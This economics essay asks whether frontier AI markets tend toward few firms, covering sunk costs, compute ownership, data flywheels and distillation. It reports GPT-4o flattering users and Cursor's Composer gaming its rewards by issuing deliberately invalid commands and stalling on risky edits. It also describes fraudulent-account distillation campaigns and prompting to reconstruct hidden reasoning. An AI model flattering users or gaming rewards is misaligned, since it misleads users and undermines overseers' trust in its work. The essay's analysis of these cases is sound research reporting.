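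### Why a growing market may not make room for more firms

Goldstein and Salib compare a fixed cost with a growing market, but firms decide how much to spend on research and training, and they spend more when there is more to win. The economist John Sutton built a theory on this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Sutton distinguished sunk costs that technology sets, such as the price of the smallest efficient plant, from endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising or research, which firms choose to make their products more attractive.

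In a simple version of the theory, *N* identical firms share a market in which customers spend *S*, and each earns *S*/*N*² before paying its fixed cost. If technology sets that cost at *F*, firms enter until *S*/*N*² = *F*, so *N* = √(*S*/*F*). With a fixed cost of $1 billion, a market of $100 billion has room for ten firms, and a market of $400 billion has room for twenty.

Now let fixed spending buy quality, and suppose that a firm must raise it by β percent to improve quality by 1 percent. The number of firms then satisfies

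*N* + 1/*N* = 2 + β/2,

and the size of the market no longer appears. When the market doubles, any given improvement in quality brings in twice as much revenue, so every firm doubles its fixed spending. The extra spending absorbs the extra revenue, and no newcomer can profitably enter.

If customers valued a model in inverse proportion to its loss, the 2020 exponent would make β equal to 1/0.05, or 20, and the market would have room for about twelve firms. Diminishing returns would then protect competition, as Goldstein and Salib hope. If customers instead found a model twice as valuable for every tenfold increase in compute, β would be about 3.3 and only three firms would survive. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured β for AI, but they show that the number of firms depends heavily on what customers will pay for a better model, which cannot be worked out from a scaling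 law.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could become much less concentrated in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, but a few firms dominated even the largest markets where advertising was heavy. In a later book on research-intensive industries, Sutton argued that concentration also depends on whether research for one product improves others. This condition fits general-purpose models well, because better training for programming can also improve a model's performance in mathematics or law.

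The record so far resembles Sutton's pattern. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the generative AI market was worth $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic alone now earns more than five times that in a quarter. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Yet the number of firms at the frontier has stayed at three or four. The market below the frontier has become more crowded. The number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Sutton's theory allows for a few heavy spenders at the top and many small firms selling cheaper products.

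Two features of AI weaken the comparison. Sutton's firms compete over a quality that all customers recognise, but Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude for writing code and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, and many may go on paying for both. Such differences let more firms survive. Much of the spending is also not fully sunk, because a company can rent out chips it no longer needs, which makes failure less costly and entry less risky. For example, SpaceX, which now houses Musk's AI laboratory, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But the deal also makes Musk's laboratory, the newcomer whose rise had most impressed Korinek and Vipra, a supplier to one of the firms it set out to beat.

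### Whether large firms run models more cheaply

The formula *F* + *cq* treats the cost of each request as constant, but in practice this cost falls at first as the number of requests grows. A frontier model can occupy many chips before it receives any requests, so a provider with few customers pays for capacity it cannot fill. The chips must also read the model's parameters from memory for each word of an answer, and they can do this for dozens of users at once in about the time they need for one. Providers therefore process requests in batches, and the fuller the batch, the less each request costs. A provider with customers in many time zones can also keep its chips busy through the night.

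The OECD counts these economies of scale among the risks to competition in models, but they probably run out well below the size of the whole market. Once a provider has filled its batches around the clock, ten times as many requests need roughly ten times as many chips. Any firm with a few percent of today's demand could probably reach that point, so inference alone gives little reason to expect a single supplier. As inference takes a larger share of total costs, the fixed cost that each firm duplicates matters less.

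Very fast growth can raise the cost of each request. Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and bought more under short-term contracts, described in its share prospectus as costing "significantly more" than its multi-year deals, according to Nolan. The ratio of its revenue to its compute bill fell from 2.08 to 1.72, and Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed mainly $5 billion of this short-term capacity. A rival with spare chips could have served the extra customers for less, so for the time being one firm could not serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. The shortage was widespread, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

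Scale does help a firm buy compute. Suppliers charge less for commitments that last years, so a newcomer that rents by the month would pay more for the same chips. Only a firm with large and credible prospects can make such commitments. Anthropic, for example, is setting up dedicated data centres and has agreed to leases for them worth $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini.

### Who owns the chips

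The five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to make $660 billion in 2026, according to figures cited by the OECD. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and its own chips provide about three quarters of that share, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

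No laboratory has cornered the supply of AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Musk's 0.6 million. The ranking is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI also estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI between 10 and 15 percent. But the leading laboratories have been expanding faster than world capacity. If this continues, within a few years each will be able to grow quickly only by outbidding the others or paying for more production.

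Concentration is higher in chips and cloud computing than in models. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market, according to the OECD's brief. By contrast, the number of developers whose models offered the best quality available at their price rose from two to eight over three years. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud services look substantially more concentrated, but they do not assume that this will last. Google's chips already compete with Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025.

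A supplier with market power can harm a frontier firm without training a better model. Anthropic rents compute mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have invested in it, buy its models and sell rival ones. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first when compute is short, and could learn about its business from what it orders. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since spread their business among several suppliers, and Anthropic has built software that moves its work between four families of chips. This makes any one supplier easier to replace, but the alternatives are mostly other very large technology firms.

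Money has not yet been the main obstacle to frontier firms' growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. If investors lost confidence, though, the companies with other income would suffer least. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns of a crash like those that followed the railway booms, which could let dominant firms absorb their weaker rivals.

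Heavy fixed costs also make some frontier firms depend on their customers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, although some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years. Its cash, short-term investments and available credit came to $146.6 billion, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate if every customer left. Its models would still work as well as before, but it could not keep paying to train better ones. Google has annual revenue of more than $400 billion, mostly from other businesses, so it could keep up for much longer without AI customers.

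## Do more users still make a better model?

Customers give a frontier firm data as well as revenue. Each request shows what someone wanted, and what they did next may show whether the answer helped. If these records improved the firm's models in ways rivals could not match by other means, losing users would reduce both its capability and its income.

### Where the data flywheel can fail

In the data flywheel, a firm logs how people use its model, selects the records worth learning from and trains on them. The model then improves enough to attract more use. A failure at any of these steps slows or stops the loop.

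An AI firm learns little from much of the use its model gets. The technology analyst Benedict Evans points out in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026) that 80 percent of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and he questions how much advantage OpenAI can gain from data on such light use. Once a firm has data from a few thousand requests for a birthday poem, another million probably add almost nothing.

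AI firms' terms of service limit which users' data they can train on. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allow it to train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opts out. OpenAI already trained on consumers' conversations by default. Both promised not to train on the work of business customers, or of developers who pay to connect their own software to the models, without their agreement. Google made a similar distinction between its consumer app and its paid business services. The business terms keep the firms from training on much of the specialised work that is hardest for them to observe elsewhere.

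Selecting useful examples from user logs is difficult because the logs show what the model answered but seldom whether the answer was right. A user who stops typing may have found what they needed or given up. The firm must turn its guesses about which answers were good into a score and train the model to raise it. If the score rewards the wrong thing, the model gets worse.

The improvement may also be small. Allcott and colleagues estimated that having Google's data would improve Bing only slightly. Customers must also notice the improvement, and in the researchers' experiment few people left Bing even when its results got worse.

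A loop can work at every step and still not lead to dominance. Suppose a firm gains 10 percent more users, and their data improves its model enough to attract another 5 percent. The data from those users attracts another 2.5 percent, and so on, until the total gain approaches 20 percent. If each round produces *g* times the gain before it, an initial gain of 10 percent grows toward 10/(1 − *g*) percent when *g* is less than 1, and grows without limit only when *g* is at least 1.

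### What the economic models predict

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an incumbent and an entrant that both learn from their customers. Customers value each firm's product at

*s* + *f*(min{*N*, *M*}),

where *s* is the product's worth without any learning, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has served customers, and *f* is what learning from them adds. After *M* periods the firm has nothing left to learn, and more data adds no value. Either firm can charge less than its costs for a while to win customers it will learn from.

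When data from each customer improves the product for everyone, as with traffic predictions in Google Maps, a firm that wins the market once keeps winning it. Yet an entrant with no data can still take over if it would make better use of the data. Suppose an incumbent has finished learning and its data adds $10 a year to the product's value for each customer. An entrant's data would add nothing in its first year and $12 in every later year. If everyone values each year at 90 percent of the one before, the incumbent's data is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = $100 and the entrant's is worth 0.9 × 12/(1 − 0.9) = $108. The entrant can therefore afford a first-year price low enough to take the market. If it needed two years to learn, its data would be worth about $97, and the incumbent would keep the market.

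A product can also learn about one customer at a time, as a thermostat learns a household's habits. This raises that customer's switching cost without improving the product for anyone else. A chatbot's memory of past conversations works the same way, and Evans describes it as "stickiness, not a network effect". When a product learns both from all its customers and about each one, customers have a reason to choose the firm they expect others to choose, because its product will improve fastest and leaving later will be hard. Hagiu and Wright think that Google's search engine probably has a real network effect of this kind, even though trying Bing costs nothing. A chatbot that remembers its users and trains on their pooled chats fits the description too. But *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright's article for the consultancy Oxera, concludes that network effects from data are usually weaker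 than ordinary ones and lock customers in less.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the learning happens at the company that builds an application on someone else's model. Cursor, for example, makes a tool for programmers that runs on models from several developers. As people use the tool, such a company learns where a model tends to fail and how best to instruct it. This makes the same model cheaper to adapt next time but does not improve the model itself.

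The economic model has two periods. In the first, a single developer sets a fee for each use of its AI model and decides how open to be, meaning how much technical detail and how many tools to publish. Openness encourages use by making the developer's model easier to adapt, but it also makes it easier to adapt a rival's model, which arrives in the second period. The strength of the flywheel, *k*, measures how much first-period use lowers the cost of adapting the same model again.

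The developer's best strategy changes abruptly at two values of *k*. Below the lower threshold, the flywheel is too weak to make keeping the customer worth the sacrifice, so the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the customer leave when the rival arrives. Above the lower threshold, it keeps the high fee but publishes much less, which makes the rival harder to adopt. Above the upper threshold, it cuts the fee. The customer then uses the model so heavily that the experience it gains keeps it from leaving, and the developer can publish more again. The table uses the values from one of the paper's illustrations.

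| Flywheel strength (*k*) | Fee per use | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Supplier in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Original developer |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising to 1.5 | Original developer |

Just above the lower threshold, one period of experience cuts the cost of adapting the same model again by about 24 percent. Just above the upper threshold, where the low fee has encouraged much heavier use, it cuts that cost by about 53 percent. The flywheel can therefore keep a customer from switching without improving the model. But the customer owns the experience, and if they can reuse part of it with another model, the developer finds it harder to keep them.

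Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, go further and derive a tendency to monopoly. In their model a firm's stock of useful data, *D*, changes at the rate

*ηQ* − *μD*,

where *Q* is how much customers use its model, *η* is how much useful data it extracts from each unit of use, and *μ* is how fast old data loses its value. They simulated four firms, one of which started with 10 percent more data than the others. When *η*/*μ* was below about 1.5, the lead faded and the four shared the market equally. Above 1.5, the leader took the whole market, however much its rivals later spent on research.

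The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that useful data grows in proportion to use, so an AI model learns as much from the millionth request for a birthday poem as from the first. Another is that returns are increasing, so doubling both data and compute multiplies the gain in capability by about 2.5. Nobody has measured *η*/*μ* for a real firm, and Zhang and Zhang set their baseline at 1.2 so that it would fall below the threshold.

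The paper's formula for the tipping point does not support the figure of 1.5 either. It includes the ratio of the data a firm gains to the data it loses, which is 1 in any steady state, however strong the flywheel is. With the paper's own values, the forces that favour the leader come to 1.58, against 0.6 for the force that restores balance. The formula therefore predicts monopoly at every flywheel strength, including those at which the simulated market stayed balanced.

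### Training without customers

Zhang and Zhang expect user feedback to matter more as AI develops, but Goldstein and Salib expect it to matter less because of reinforcement learning. A firm can now build an environment, a virtual workplace in which a model practises a task and software scores the result. A programming environment might contain a copy of a real project with a bug in it, and tests that pass only once the model has fixed the bug.

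A firm can run such an environment continuously without any customers. It needs engineers to design good problems and scoring rules, and compute for the model's attempts. Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". If they are right, the advantage in training comes from paying the fixed costs of research and compute, which a well-funded firm can do even with few users.

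The argument is strongest where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Goldstein and Salib concede that it may not hold for every kind of work. To learn an electrician's work, for example, a model might have to watch a job by video and direct the person doing it. But they doubt that the resulting data would count as user data, since the firm might well be paying the electrician.

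Even in programming, a training environment does not fully reproduce the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer. They find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, who may give vague instructions, change course halfway or dislike a solution that passes every test. Models that imitate users can fill part of the gap, but they introduce their own errors.

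### When users' approval made a model worse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

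The company's tests missed the problem. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new version seemed to please the users who tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

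Goldstein and Salib cite the episode as a sign that more user data can make a model worse. It is not a clean test, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company has not isolated the effect of the buttons, which it still considers often useful. But more clicks would not have helped, since a larger sample would only have measured the same preference for agreeable answers more precisely. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That also requires data from users, but the data takes longer to collect. OpenAI's tests also missed a fault that the company found only after the release to everyone.

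### Coding agents that learn from real sessions

Cursor provides the best-documented case of usage data improving a model. It trains its model, Composer, mainly in simulated environments, but in March 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that it had begun to train on live sessions as well. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from user sessions, and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks that the new version does no worse on a set of tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

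In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, programmers kept the model's edits in their code 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also responded 10.3 percent faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself, but they added to those from training in environments that Cursor had designed to resemble real work as closely as possible.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards, as GPT-4o had. At first Cursor discarded any session in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users,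 who have work to finish and complain when it goes badly. An edit's survival in a programmer's code is also a better sign of quality than a click of approval.

This method makes a firm depend on its current users more than a search engine does. Cursor wants reactions to the version it is currently training, because older records make training harder and more likely to go wrong. The rewards are also noisy, so each cycle needs a large batch of sessions. If half its users left, such a firm would immediately lose half its new training data, and its old records would be a poor substitute.

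A later version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2 percent on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On a separate index, Composer cost $0.44 per task, while Opus cost $4.14 on its most expensive setting. Cursor designed its benchmark to resemble its customers' work, so the comparison favours Composer. It also does not separate the effect of live sessions from that of other training. Still, the result suggests that a smaller firm with the right users can compete with frontier firms on one kind of work.

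Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, that would be learning about a single customer. It would raise that organisation's switching cost but do little for other customers.

### Did AI firms learn from their customers' research?

In September 2026, researchers in two fields said that AI firms had announced results much like unpublished work the researchers had already entered into those firms' products. If a firm learned from such work, one expert's sessions might have been worth more to it than millions of ordinary chats.

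Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

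According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Its consumer terms would have allowed it to train on chats from users who had not opted out, so only the company's records could confirm the denial.

The other dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 5 September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes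 both sides. Buckmaster, who had put all the drafts into Codex, asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI answered that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set its agents to work on all those still open. They found the solution in about 88 hours. Live Science reported that the company denies having seen Buckmaster's work and says prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the project's earlier drafts. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* that Buckmaster believes the work in Codex influenced OpenAI's direction.

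No public evidence shows that either firm trained on the disputed research. OpenAI does say it benefited from a rumour that the problem was within reach, but a firm can hear such a rumour without reading anyone's files. Even unproven suspicions could leave the firms with less data, because researchers who fear losing credit can opt out of training or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no outside firm sees their work.

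### Many users or a few experts

User data helps least on tasks where software can check the result, because a firm can produce as many practice problems for the model as it can pay for. It helps more when a good result depends on the user, such as when the model must decide how much of someone's code to change or when to ask a question. One person's reaction is a poor guide to these decisions, so the firm needs reactions from many users.

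A firm doesn't need most of the market to detect improvements in its model, however. Suppose that 50 percent of users approve of a model's answers and the firm wants to detect an improvement of one percentage point. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 39,000 sessions with each version. To detect a tenth of a point, it needs about 3.9 million. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, but a rival with a hundredth as many could collect either sample within days. Collecting ten times as many sessions reduces the smallest difference a firm can detect only to about a third of its previous size.

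A larger user base helps more with rare tasks, because even a popular product collects few examples of them. It may also help more as agents take on longer jobs, because each user then gives feedback less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be clearer, though, since people will be judging finished work.

In specialised fields, a few experts do more to improve a model than a large number of ordinary users. Most people cannot tell whether a legal argument or an analysis of an enzyme is correct, so their approval is weak evidence of its quality. The experts need not be customers, since frontier firms already pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write problems and grade answers, often through contractors such as Surge AI and Mercor. Rivals can hire the same people. An expert's unpublished research is harder to buy, so the September disputes are important even though few people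 were involved.

A frontier firm could therefore lose most of its users and still improve its models, as long as it had money for compute and experts and enough users left to show it where the models fail. That could change if models learned continuously from their work for customers, which Evans considers the most obvious way for AI to acquire a network effect. The firm's model would then stop learning from each customer who left, and a rival's model could learn from that customer instead.

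## How does distillation work, and how far does it let rivals catch up?

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. Frontier firms sell their models' answers, so even a rival with few users and little compute can collect millions of them as training data. If distillation works well, a firm that spends billions of dollars on research is partly paying for its rivals' progress, and its lead lasts only as long as they take to copy it.

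### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large model into a smaller one that needs less computing power to run. An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, such as that a handwritten digit is a 2. A trained model also assigns a probability to each wrong answer. It might give a carelessly written 2 a small chance of being a 3 and a much smaller chance of being a 7. The smaller model, called the student, can learn from these probabilities which digits resemble each other, which it could not learn from that one label.

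A good teacher is usually so sure of the right answer that the other probabilities are tiny, so Hinton and colleagues softened them. A model first gives each possible answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ and then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. If the teacher scores the digits 2, 3 and 7 at 10, 5 and 2, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.03 percent. At a temperature of 5 they are 64, 23 and 13 percent, and the wrong answers have much more influence on the student.

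Training then adjusts the student to reduce the loss

*L* = −*αT*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ − (1 − *α*) log *r*.

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same raised temperature, and *r* is the probability that the student gives the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the second is lowest when the student is certain of the correct answer. The weight *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Raising the temperature weakens the adjustments from the first term, and the factor *T*² offsets this.

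Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits. A small network trained only on labels misread 146 of them, and the large teacher misread 67. A network of the same small size that learned from the teacher misread 74. In a speech recognition experiment, a model trained on 3 percent of the usual data classified 44.5 percent of short slices of sound correctly. With help from a teacher trained on all the data, it reached 57 percent. A model trained on all the data reached 58.9 percent.

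### Learning from text alone

Customers of a frontier firm usually see only the text its model writes. Epoch AI points out that training on this text is not distillation in the original sense, although most people now call it that. A language model writes by drawing each word or fragment at random according to its probabilities. If the teacher gives "rose" a probability of 70 percent and "fell" 30 percent, any one answer contains only one of those words. The student learns by reducing −log *q* for the word that appears. Over many samples, this averages to −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, the sum in Hinton's first term at a temperature of 1. The text therefore carries the same information on average, but the rival needs many more examples to recover it.

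A rival starts with a model it has already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The rival writes prompts that call for the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers. It checks the answers, for example by running any code they contain, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. The most useful answers include the reasoning that led to them, which is why some frontier firms hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

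In reinforcement learning, a rival can also use the teacher to score the student's attempts at tasks whose results software cannot check. The student then learns from its own attempts and does not have to copy the teacher's wording.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Nobody objects when frontier firms distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but there is a dispute over rivals distilling those models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

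| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. The campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why no single account stood out. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is one way to get around a firm's decision to hide that reasoning.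 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its account describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the Chinese companies and supports US controls on chip exports to China. It argues that these companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that the controls are therefore working better than they seem to.

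The exchanges contained little text by the standards of AI training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set, which is roughly the size DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Coding sessions are often longer, and Epoch AI uses a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax. At that length, all the exchanges would total 160 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of the same set.

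A small share of the training text can still have a large effect. A model learns language, facts and programming from trillions of ordinary tokens, but it learns how to use that knowledge in a long task from a much smaller set of worked answers. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens, an eighth of the 32 billion, to distil its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges would be only about 300 million tokens, but some of its prompts used Claude as a grader, and a grade of one or two tokens can affect what a model learns from a whole attempt at a task.

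### The dispute over Kimi K3

The accusations became a diplomatic matter in July 2026, after Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

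Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied with a joke that the company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as dating Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July. Those dates appear to be wrong, as scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's. That is still too short to train a large model from scratch, but it may be long enough to improve one that is nearly finished.

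China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said they ignored how soon Chinese models follow American ones. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes in an introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

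In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint US warning about Chinese distillation campaigns, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies say that the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They advise American firms to share information about suspicious accounts and to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom a firm wrongly suspects.

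Parts of the warning are inconsistent. It lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out only after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, but the agencies do not say so. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as a free download. The campaigns may still have happened, and Anthropic's account is more specific. But without the underlying evidence, these errors make it harder to accept the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

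Closing accounts may not stop distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The frontier firm would then see only ordinary customer use.

### How much ability a student gains

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open-weight models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its abilities. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, they barely improved except on tasks that resembled their training examples.

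Student models gain much more when they learn from worked reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, before this training and 15 afterwards. A copy trained on the researchers' full collection of 59,000 examples solved 16. The Qwen model probably had most of the necessary mathematics already, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length.

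DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 47 percent on the AIME, a mathematics exam. Another, trained on 800,000 written examples that DeepSeek had prepared mostly with R1, scored 72.6 percent. Learning from the stronger model was both cheaper and more effective than using reinforcement learning on the smaller one. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing limits would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

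The same experiment shows how much performance a small student loses. The figures below, which Epoch AI collected, compare R1 with four of its students. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
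| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students kept most of R1's ability on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, but lost far more on the AIME and GPQA. A customer who tested only the easier problems would notice little difference between the teacher and a student with less than a quarter as many active parameters.

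Distillation also has limits for larger students. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple compared students with models of the same size trained on ordinary text, from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a trained teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient, but only up to an amount of compute that rose with the size of the student. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which are not available to a rival who buys only its text.

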